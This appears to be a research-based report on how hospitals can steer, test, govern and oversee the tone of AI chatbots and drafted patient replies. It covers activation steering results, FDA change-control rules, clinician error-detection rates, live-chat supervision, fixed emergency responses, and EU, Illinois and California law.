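Jisun tested how far steering could raise warmth in three small models. A classifier scored warmth from 0 to 2. Jisun compared the increase from steering with the natural gap, which is the difference in warmth between a model's replies to emotional and neutral messages.

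| Model | Natural gap | Rise from steering | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.10 | 0.29 | About 26% |
| Llama | 1.39 | 0.11 | About 8% |
| Gemma | 1.29 | 0.05 | About 4% |

Tripling the usual maximum strength changed Gemma's text a great deal but barely raised its warmth score. Jisun didn't establish that human readers would notice a difference in any of the models.

The hospital wants less reassurance, and Jisun also steered the models in that direction. The scores fell by about 0.14 in Qwen and Llama and 0.01 in Gemma, so this evidence suggests that steering is also a weak way to make a model less warm.

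Ha and colleagues found that changing one EPITOME component often changed the others. These are the shifts in classifier scores, also from 0 to 2, when they steered at a strength of 1 in either direction:

| Change | Model | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer emotional reactions | Llama | −0.22 | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| | Qwen | −0.26 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| | Mistral | −0.29 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
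| More explorations | Llama | −0.23 | −0.06 | +0.57 |
| | Qwen | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.12 |
| | Mistral | −0.04 | −0.11 | +0.05 |

Raising explorations lowered the other two components in every model, though some drops were tiny. Ha and colleagues suggest that questions may take up space that sympathy would have filled. The first three rows are more encouraging for the hospital. In Llama and Mistral, replies with less emotional reaction scored higher for understanding, which might suit a patient who wants somebody to take the wait seriously without gushing.

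The researchers excluded very short posts and any that mentioned suicide or self-harm, so these results don't cover some of the patients a hospital would worry about most.

#### Strength and side effects

Increasing the steering strength, α, doesn't always strengthen an emotion proportionally, and can even weaken it. In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) steered models towards eight emotions at strengths of 5, 10 and 50. The average emotional score of a small Qwen model rose from 69.5 without steering to 72.5, 76.2 and 84.2, so a strength of 50 produced only about five times the gain of a strength of 5. In Llama, the disgust score rose from 51.3 to 61.6 at the lowest strength, fell to 54.2 at the middle one and reached 63.1 at the highest. The hospital should test each setting that staff can choose, because a middle setting may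 have a weaker effect than a lower one.

Applying a direction too strongly can also ruin the text. At the highest setting, one of Jisun's directions made Gemma repeat itself, and only 13% of its tokens were distinct.

The broadest comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), favours prompting. It tested 23 methods, including prompts, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on two sizes of Gemma, and measured how well each produced a target concept and how it affected fluency, knowledge, reasoning, safety and truthfulness. No activation steering method produced the concept more strongly than the main prompting method without causing more side effects. When the researchers steered models answering in other languages, the effect often survived, but the answers tended to become less relevant and less fluent. A hospital with Spanish-speaking patients would need to test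 for this in Spanish.

The targets were general concepts, not empathy, and both models are small and old. A hospital that can fix its biopsy replies with an instruction has little reason to steer. Steering is more useful when a prompt keeps failing, or when engineers need a control they can raise and lower without rewriting the prompt. They could have the software steer only when a patient's record shows a pending result, so that it doesn't affect replies to someone asking about parking.

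### Combining training with control at run time

A hospital doesn't have to choose between training a behaviour into the model and controlling it later. In attribute-conditioned training, the team labels every reply in the corpus for some quality, such as "reassurance: none", "some" or "strong", and includes the label in the input. The model then learns

p(reply | patient's message, label; θ)

When the model runs, the software supplies the label the hospital wants, and could automatically supply "none" if a biopsy result is pending. Each of Zhang and Ive's training examples included a similar label, the patient's emotion, just before the therapist's reply.

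The model will learn to link each label with whatever tends to accompany it in the corpus. If the replies with no reassurance mostly came from brisk doctors, choosing "none" will make the model's replies brisk as well. The team can prevent this by writing some replies that are warm, detailed and free of predictions. It should also test unusual combinations, such as a terrified patient with the label "none", since the corpus may contain few of them.

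Another hybrid, called distillation, starts with a prompt and puts its effect into the weights. The team writes the instructions, tests them, and uses them to generate replies to thousands of messages. It then fine-tunes the model on those replies without the instructions, so that

p(reply | message; new θ) ≈ p(reply | instructions, message; old θ)

The distilled model needs a shorter prompt, so it can answer faster, and an auditor can still read the instructions it was trained to follow. But deleting a line from those instructions no longer changes the model's replies. To fix the biopsy replies, the team would have to edit the old prompt, generate new replies, have clinicians check them and train the model again. Distillation therefore makes sense only once the prompt has stopped changing, and a hospital should keep a short live prompt for urgent corrections.

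A prompt's effect can also go into a steering module. In *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), the researchers compared a model's internal state with and without an instruction, and found that the instruction changed it strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering pushes equally hard at every token. They trained a module to imitate the uneven pattern:

new h = h + α · λ(h) · v

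Here the module calculates λ from the current state, so the push can be strong at "Most biopsies" and close to zero at "Thursday". Heyman and Vandeputte report that their best versions beat other steering methods and compared well with prompting on two kinds of test. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, one of these modules raised the target concept's score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but it had side effects. The idea is promising, but using it to fix one sentence would require a hospital to take on a research project.

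### Edits that nobody checks

With prompting, almost anyone can change the tone after deployment in a few minutes, which is both its great advantage and the reason it can go wrong. Suppose one manager adds "Never alarm patients" after a complaint, another adds "Keep replies under 80 words", and a third adds "End on a positive note". Each line is reasonable, but together they could easily produce a short, cheerful reply that doesn't tell the patient to call about a fever. OpenAI's training changes went wrong in the same way, and a hospital's prompt edits will usually get far less testing.

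OpenAI expected its update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Afterwards the company concluded that no launch is really small, and promised to explain even subtle changes. Clinicians need the same notice so that they know to read drafts more carefully after the tone instructions change.

A hospital can keep most of the speed of prompt editing with a few rules. Only named people should edit the live prompt, each edit should have a version number and a reason, and someone other than its author should run the standard tests before release. In an emergency, the hospital can allow an untested edit that expires after a few days unless someone tests it by then. Staff could then stop the biopsy promises the same night without leaving a hurried sentence in the prompt for two years.

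### A new model under the same prompt

The tone can also change even if the hospital edits nothing. Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that focused on personality and helpfulness, all under the same product name. An instruction that prevented over-reassurance in one version might be too weak for a more agreeable one. It might also be too strong for a version that follows instructions more strictly, which could then refuse even to say when results usually arrive.

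More than the tone can change after deployment. The law firm briefing *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (Hall Render, 2026) notes that an outside company's model may also affect what a product refuses to answer, its content policies and the format of its output. A change in format could break a system like RECAP, whose later stages depend on the model filling in earlier ones correctly.

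Where the provider offers dated versions of a model, hospitals should request one of those instead of a name that always points to the latest version. This only postpones the change to a new model. Hospitals using GPT-4.1, for example, will have to switch when OpenAI retires it in January 2027. Hospitals should run their full tests on the replacement while the old version is still available for comparison.

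To catch unannounced changes, the hospital can send the same 200 biopsy messages to the live system every week and count the replies that predict a good result. Suppose the usual rate is 4%, or 8 replies. Chance alone will move the count around, with a standard deviation of about

√(200 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 2.8

An alarm at 17 or more, just over three standard deviations above the average, would go off by mistake only once every several years. If an update raised the true rate to 12%, the hospital would expect 24 such replies, and the alarm would have about a 95% chance of going off in the first week. A smaller rise, to 6% for example, would usually go unnoticed for months, so staff should also look for a gradual upward trend.

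### When a change needs the FDA's review

In the United States, some of these changes may need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), depending first on whether the system is a medical device. Software is broadly a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A tool that drafts replies for a clinician to check may not qualify, but a chatbot that tells patients whether to seek emergency care is more likely to. The line isn't clear, and *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the agency's latest paper doesn't explain which generative AI functions count as devices.

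Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker generally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changes to the riskiest devices, which need full approval, generally require a supplement to that approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

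Under these rules, the significance of a change depends on what it might do to patients, not on whether it is a short prompt edit or a large retraining project. A correction to the greeting would hardly count. The biopsy edit is harder to judge because it concerns tone but could also alter what the system tells people about their results. The maker should test it and record the reasons for its decision before concluding that no submission is needed.

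#### Getting changes approved in advance

A maker can avoid a new submission for each change with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The agency's current advice is in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which was still the latest version in late 2026. It recommends three parts, and for the biopsy replies they might look like this:

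| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| The planned changes | Edits to the tone instructions that reduce predictions about pending results, with no change to medical advice or to which patients use the system |
| How the maker will develop, test and release them | A fixed set of messages, a limit on any rise in errors, named reviewers and a way to restore the old prompt |
| Their likely effects | Fewer false promises, with a risk of colder replies or missing advice, and how the maker will control that risk |

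If an edit fits the plan and passes its tests, the maker can release it without another submission. If the same update also lets the system decide which patients should see a doctor sooner, it goes beyond this plan, and the maker has to consider a new one. A plan could also cover retraining or a weaker adapter if the maker described those changes beforehand. It can't cover a complaint nobody anticipated, so a maker should ideally include tone adjustments from the beginning.

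Hospitals shouldn't assume that a vendor has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports on a study covering 2023 to 2025 which found that most makers of AI-enabled devices were not using one. A hospital should also ask before editing the prompt of an authorised device, because the FDA reviewed only the vendor's version.

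#### What was still undecided in late 2026

The FDA has not settled how to treat changes to generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which requests feedback and changes no policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency counts prompts among the parts through which such a device can change, along with models, guardrails and information retrieval. The options for controlling changes range from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before release.

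Changes by an outside provider are especially hard to manage. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a device regulation specialist points out that current quality rules call for new checks after a design change, but a generative system's performance can drift without any distinct change. The FDA holds that the device maker must evaluate the finished product, even if another company supplies the model. It asked how makers should detect a provider's updates, and whether contracts or technical controls could help. It also raised the idea of letting a provider describe its model to the agency in a confidential file that device makers could cite in their own submissions.

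Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500, with conflicting advice. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. An answer still may not be close, since the FDA first proposed change control plans for AI in a 2019 discussion paper and issued its final guidance on them only in December 2024.

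Until the rules are clearer, a hospital can get some of this protection by contract. It can require the vendor to give notice before changing the prompt or the model, to share test results for the new version, and to keep the old version running until the hospital has repeated its own tests.

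## How clinicians review, correct and stop replies

Improving the prompt or retraining the model only helps later patients, so clinicians also need a way to override a bad reply that they are reviewing or that has already been sent. For most kinds of override, it makes no difference whether the system was prompted or fine-tuned to sound kind, because the clinician acts on the words themselves. Srinivasan and colleagues, however, count the ability to override replies among the advantages of prompting over fine-tuning.

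### Five chances to step in

| When | What a person can do | Which systems allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Before any conversation | Ban certain promises or actions, and fix the wording for emergencies | Any, if separate software enforces the limits |
| Before the reply | Correct the system's reading of the patient's emotions | Only systems that write out such a reading and depend on it |
| Before sending | Edit, replace or discard the draft | Any that drafts for a clinician |
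| During a live chat | Take over or end the conversation | Any, if someone built the controls and someone is watching |
| Afterwards | Contact the patient and correct the mistake | Any that keeps records |

Only the second row depends on how the system produces empathy. A hospital choosing between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one should therefore give little weight to the ability to override, unless it plans to edit emotion profiles.

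Limits set beforehand work best when a separate program checks every finished reply and blocks any that breaks a rule. Prompting or training the model never to predict recovery makes such predictions rarer, but it can still produce them. A separate check works well for wording that software can match exactly, such as "I have placed an order" from a system that can't order anything. It works less well for tone, because a filter that blocks "You'll be feeling better soon" will let through "There are brighter days ahead."

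### Correcting the emotion profile

Nobody seems to have tried letting clinicians correct an emotion profile, such as RECAP's, before the system writes its reply. The two oncology fellows in the RECAP study rated only finished replies.

The closest evidence is *Editing with AI* (2025), in which nine ophthalmologists corrected answers that a language model had written for patients. Editing the text directly was precise, but it took more work than telling the model what to change, which introduced errors. Changing an emotion profile is similar to telling the model what to change, since the clinician alters an input and the model writes a new reply, which someone then has to read in full. Deleting a single bad sentence is quicker and safer than changing the profile.

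Profile editing makes more sense when a clinician knows something relevant to many replies. But RECAP has no memory, so the correction would be lost when the patient wrote again unless the hospital's software stored it. A stored correction would need an expiry date, because a patient who was terrified before a scan may be relieved after it.

Clinicians should be able to add emotions as well as change the ratings of existing ones. If a patient is mainly ashamed of needing their sons' help, lowering the "anxiety" rating won't fix the reply. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that feelings such as shame or obligation may not fit RECAP's structure well, and that its factors, such as control and uncertainty, reflect Western clinical norms.

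### What clinicians do with drafts

Editing drafts is the form of override with the most evidence. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at the Groningen hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians saw each patient's message beside a GPT-4 draft and chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page. The system didn't let them send a draft without reviewing it.

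Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but in more than half of those, the final message had less than a 10% word match with the draft. They kept a meaningful part of the draft in 227 replies, about a quarter of the total.

In one example from the study, a clinician overrode the medical advice in a draft reply and made the tone warmer. The draft told a patient, rather flatly, that norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and that it would be best to send the sample after that. The clinician opened with sympathy about the stomach flu, advised waiting four weeks instead, and explained what would happen if the result was high.

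Use of the drafts varied widely between specialties. Neurologists started from the draft in 95% of replies and ear, nose and throat doctors in 93%, compared with 30% for gastroenterologists and 21% for oncologists. Every specialty had the same prompts, which may suit some kinds of question better than others. The oncology figure comes from only 70 replies, but it gives some reason to doubt that oncologists will welcome these drafts.

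The drafts saved almost no time overall. Clinicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds for those who started from a blank page. But they took 53 seconds to begin, compared with 34, presumably because they had more to read. The total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

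The clinicians could override any draft completely, but they had no access to the prompts behind it, which the hospital fixed before launch. An agreement with Epic prevents the researchers from publishing the prompts. The researchers conclude that their results point to safe use, but they measured edits and time, not medical errors.

#### Low use and uncertain savings

Other hospitals have had similar experiences. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In the live pilots that reported a rate, clinicians used 12% to 36% of drafts. In one of those pilots, clinicians sent 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

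In another study, access to drafts increased the time physicians spent reading and did not change their reply time. They tended to keep the draft's pleasantries and rewrite the substance, although some found the tone "overly nice". In a third, clinicians saved no time but reported a lighter task load and less exhaustion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) also reports inconsistent time savings but many clinicians who felt less burdened. That is a real benefit, and starting from a kind sentence may be easier than writing one at the end of a long day.

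*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies, and that better prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20%. But the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response, so staff had extra text in front of them for messages that needed no answer. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, which appears to cover the same study, reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing may cancel this out.

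Most of these pilots used GPT-4 or a weaker model, often with little access to the patient's record. The Mayo Clinic's drafts, which were based on a search of the record, were better, and clinicians probably use better drafts more often. Cao and colleagues still conclude that a person must review each of the Mayo Clinic's drafts, partly because of occasional concerns about the clinical recommendations.

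#### More editing or less?

In July 2026, Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* reported that drafts may add to primary care clinicians' editing, based on the Dartmouth study that compared prompting with fine-tuning. In that study, however, Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that the best systems would reduce clinicians' edits by 25–26%.

The two accounts are compatible. On real messages, small models with minimal instructions scored only 0.10 on the same measure, which would mean a 10% reduction, and their drafts contained a lot of text that a clinician would have to delete. The estimate also assumes that adding a sentence takes as much work as deleting one. Nobody timed clinicians as they edited, so the study doesn't show whether drafts save work.

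The kind of work a draft leaves for the clinician may matter more than the amount. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, told Patient Care Online that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." Only 5% of the minimally prompted drafts included a question about the patient's medication, compared with 30% of clinicians' replies. When a draft lacks a question it needs, the sympathy is already written, but the clinician has to notice the omission.

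Seegmiller and colleagues suggest that software could sometimes offer a short nudge about what to cover instead of a draft. For the chemotherapy patient, it might be "Ask about fever and fluids." The clinician would write the whole reply, so they couldn't approve a model's plausible sentence without checking it, but they would get no help with tone.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Hospitals rely on review to catch dangerous drafts, but it catches fewer than they might expect. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four drafts contained errors. The physicians missed 66.6% of these on average, and only one addressed the errors in all four.

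To see what this could mean in a clinic, multiply four numbers:

dangerous replies sent = drafts × share used × share that are dangerous × share missed

In a simulation included in Hu and colleagues' review, about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to invented oncology messages posed a risk of severe harm or death. If that rate held and clinicians used all of 1,000 such drafts, about 70 would be dangerous, and reviewers who missed two thirds of those would send about 47.

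That is close to a worst case, since clinicians don't use every draft and current models probably make fewer dangerous mistakes. The table shows how many dangerous replies would be sent per 1,000 drafts under other assumptions, with the miss rate kept at 66.6%.

| Drafts used | If 7% are dangerous | If 1% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 47 | 7 |
| 580, the share that Groningen's clinicians started from | 27 | 4 |
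| 200, a typical share in the American pilots | 9 | 1 |

Even the lowest figure is one dangerous reply for every 1,000 drafts, and a large hospital might produce that many in a day.

The miss rate is also uncertain. Twenty physicians each reviewed four flawed drafts, which gave only 80 chances to catch an error, so the true rate could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. Errors are probably rarer in real use than in the simulation, where 4 of the 18 drafts were flawed, and people searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. But physicians may read more carefully when a real patient will receive the message.

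Clinicians may also reject many of the worst drafts before editing. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look for errors in 1,570 drafts at Stanford. The model flagged an average of 0.27 errors per draft that clinicians used and 0.69 per draft they discarded. The used drafts were less likely to answer incompletely or lack empathy, but slightly more likely to miss a need for urgent care (by 1.1 percentage points) or to leave out advice on what to do if the patient got worse (by 0.4 points).

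The researchers had expected clinicians to reject obvious flaws and let subtle ones through. Their evidence that clinicians let subtle flaws through is weak. Clinicians used only 132 of the drafts, so a difference of 1.1 percentage points amounts to one or two messages. The checker's labels also matched a physician's exactly on only half of 100 drafts.

#### A second reader

Having two people read each draft would reduce the number of missed errors. If each reader independently misses two thirds of the errors, both will miss 4/9 of them, and the 47 dangerous replies will fall to 31. Getting the miss rate below 10% would take six such readers. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because two tired clinicians will often overlook the same thing.

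Having a second language model read the replies is cheaper, but it may not notice when something is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes of medical consultations and made copies with one fact removed, added or altered. They checked how often AI judges scored the flawed copy below the original, where guessing would give 0.5. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when a fact was added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when one was removed. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt improvement didn't produce a usable detector of missing facts.

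Asking a model "Is anything missing?" doesn't tell it what to look for, so Fox and colleagues had it list the facts from the consultation and check the note for each one. Their better detector flagged 36.9% of notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of complete ones. It still missed most omissions, but this was an improvement, since the judges had previously been close to guessing.

The same approach should suit draft messages to patients, although they differ from clinical notes. For a chemotherapy patient who reports a fever, the checklist would require only that the reply tell the patient to call now and include the phone number. If the number were missing, software could display "No phone number" beside the draft, which is more useful to a busy nurse than a general warning to read carefully.

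Clinicians disagree, however, about what belongs on the checklist. When Seegmiller and colleagues compared clinicians' replies to the same messages, they found almost no agreement on when to include a backup plan (0.06 out of 1). Some clinicians thought the benefit of such plans didn't justify the burden on patients. A hospital should decide which warnings are compulsory before it asks anyone to check for them.

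### Does a warm tone hide mistakes?

A warm draft might make clinicians less suspicious of its medical content. No study seems to have tested this directly by showing clinicians the same error in a warm draft and a plain one.

The indirect evidence at most suggests that a warm tone makes clinicians more likely to miss errors. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were empathetic, although most had just missed most of the errors. The simulation had no colder drafts for comparison, so the misses may have had nothing to do with tone. At Stanford, clinicians were less likely to use drafts that lacked empathy, so warmth may at least keep them from rejecting a draft at first glance. Experienced clinicians may also skip the comforting sentences and go straight to the dose, in which case the only harm from warmth would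 be a longer message.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by planting errors in eight drafts and writing a warm and a plain version of each, with the same medical content and similar length. Each physician would review four warm drafts and four plain ones, mixed in with error-free drafts. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 67% to 77% would take about 315 readings each of warm and plain drafts, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing two versions of a system. That would require about 80 physicians, four times as many as in the original simulation.

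In the meantime, a simple precaution would be for the software to list the draft's medical statements separately, above the full message. The clinician would then check a statement such as "Call if your temperature reaches 38°C" before reading the expressions of sympathy.

### Watching a live chat

In live chat, the patient has usually read the reply before anyone can edit it. Two studies with real patients show how staff can supervise these chats and how much time it takes them.

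*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent primary care visit. A physician the patient could not see watched each whole conversation through a shared screen and recorded any safety interruption. The patient's own doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit, so a second clinician could catch mistakes.

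In a study of AMIE, Google's AI chatbot, 98 of 114 enrolled patients completed both the chat and the visit (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). Supervisors never had to stop a chat on the safety grounds set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one statement that AMIE had made up. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

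No stops in 98 chats is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The six chats also matter, because a hospital that counted only stopped chats would record a perfect result and lose the information most useful for improving the system. Hospitals should therefore log every correction, however small.

Few hospitals could supervise every chat this way. If each chat lasts 20 minutes, a service with 300 chats a day would need 100 hours of physicians' time daily. A physician who is free to watch a chat could often talk to the patient instead. Watching every chat is more realistic during a trial or the first weeks after launch.

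In the Therabot trial, trained staff reviewed every reply after the chatbot had sent it and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice.

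The 106 people with access to Therabot sent an average of about 260 messages each, or roughly 27,000 altogether. Staff corrected 13 replies, which is about one for every 2,000 messages, or one for every eight people. A vendor could truthfully quote only the first rate, so a hospital should ask for both.

Staff supervised Therabot, a fine-tuned model, even though its weights are unreadable, but they couldn't act before the patient read the reply. A correction the next morning may be good enough for poor advice about sleep, but it may be far too late if the chatbot has told a chemotherapy patient that a temperature of 38.5°C can wait.

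A hospital that wants clinicians to take over chats also has to plan the handover. The clinician needs to see the conversation so far on the same screen and be able to stop the model from replying while they type. The patient also needs a message saying that a person has joined. Without it, a frightened patient may not realise that they can now ask for things a chatbot couldn't do.

### Why emergencies need fixed rules

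If a patient describes chest pain, a fever during chemotherapy or a plan to end their life, the system shouldn't generate a new reply each time. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that such replies can lose urgency, and a model that varies its wording will sometimes vary its advice. Clinicians can instead approve one fixed response in advance and test that the software delivers it every time.

The rule has to run outside the language model that writes the empathetic replies. For chemotherapy patients, ordinary code could check for a temperature of 38°C or more, stop the model from answering, display the approved text and alert the nurse on duty. It should do this no matter how calm the patient sounds.

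Code that looks for numbers will miss "I'm burning up and can't stop shivering", so the hospital also needs a classifier or second model trained to recognise emergencies in ordinary language. Either check alone should trigger the response, and the main model shouldn't be able to cancel it.

Such a system will raise many false alarms. If 10 in every 10,000 messages mention self-harm, and the detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will raise about 9.5 true alarms and 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200 false ones. Staff would check about 22 messages to find each person at risk, which is a reasonable amount of work. But the hospital needs enough staff to do it, because people who receive 21 false alarms for each real one may start to ignore them.

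If the software responds to an alarm by ending the chat and leaving a phone number, a suicidal person may be alone in the middle of the night with only that number. Therabot has three built-in safeguards for high-risk chats, according to Crisis Now, and it lets the user keep talking while it tries to provide crisis support. A hospital could also keep the chat open while a person is on the way, provided that the crisis number stays on the screen and the model can't talk the user out of calling it.

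Draft-reply systems need these rules too. A patient may send a message about a fever at 11 p.m. on a Friday, and even a warm, accurate draft won't help if nobody reviews it until Monday, so the software should alert someone when such a message arrives.

### What the law requires

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment, and systems that triage patients for emergency care. A high-risk system must log events automatically, and the maker and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also mentions the tendency to rely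 too much on a machine's output.

None of these duties is a reason to choose prompting over fine-tuning. A fine-tuned chatbot with good logs and a stop button makes them easier to meet than a prompted one with neither.

The Act as passed applied these duties to emergency triage systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a hospital should confirm which date applies to its product before it signs a contract. A separate duty, to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, was due to start on 2 August 2026.

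Many drafting tools may fall outside the high-risk group. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues state that the EU's Medical Device Regulation doesn't cover the Groningen tool, because its purpose is to reduce administrative work and a clinician always reviews the output. This reasoning is easier to accept for a draft that answers a request for paperwork than for one that tells a patient whether a symptom is normal.

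The Act also treats many emotion recognition systems as high-risk, but it defines them as systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. An emotion profile based on typed messages wouldn't count. If a hospital later added a voice version that inferred fear from a patient's tone, that version might count.

#### Illinois and California

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has restricted AI in therapy since August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative and supporting tasks, but they may not let it communicate with clients therapeutically, make therapeutic decisions or produce treatment plans that they haven't reviewed. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

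Illinois also bars licensed professionals from using AI to detect emotions or mental states in therapy. This could rule out a RECAP-style emotion profile for a therapist there, even though the profile is meant to make the system easier to supervise. A fine-tuned model that doesn't record an estimate of the client's emotions might attract less attention, so a law about oversight could end up favoring a system that is harder to supervise. The restriction concerns therapy, so it probably wouldn't affect an oncology nurse who answers questions about nausea.

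Since January 2025, a California law known as AB 3030 has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to add a notice to AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information. The notice must tell the patient that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. It must appear at the top of a letter or email and stay visible throughout a chat. Messages about appointments and bills don't need the notice.

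Messages that a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed don't need a notice that software wrote them. This exemption gives hospitals a good reason to keep a clinician involved, but it relies on reviewers catching errors. If they miss two thirds of errors, as they did in Biro and colleagues' simulation, a patient could receive a dangerous message with no sign that software wrote it.

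A hospital can still add a notice that AI was involved, and it would probably lose little goodwill by doing so. In a survey experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, 1,455 members of a patient advisory group read replies to invented messages. They were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had been involved, but they still preferred the AI-drafted replies to those written by physicians. They liked the shortest of the notices they saw best.
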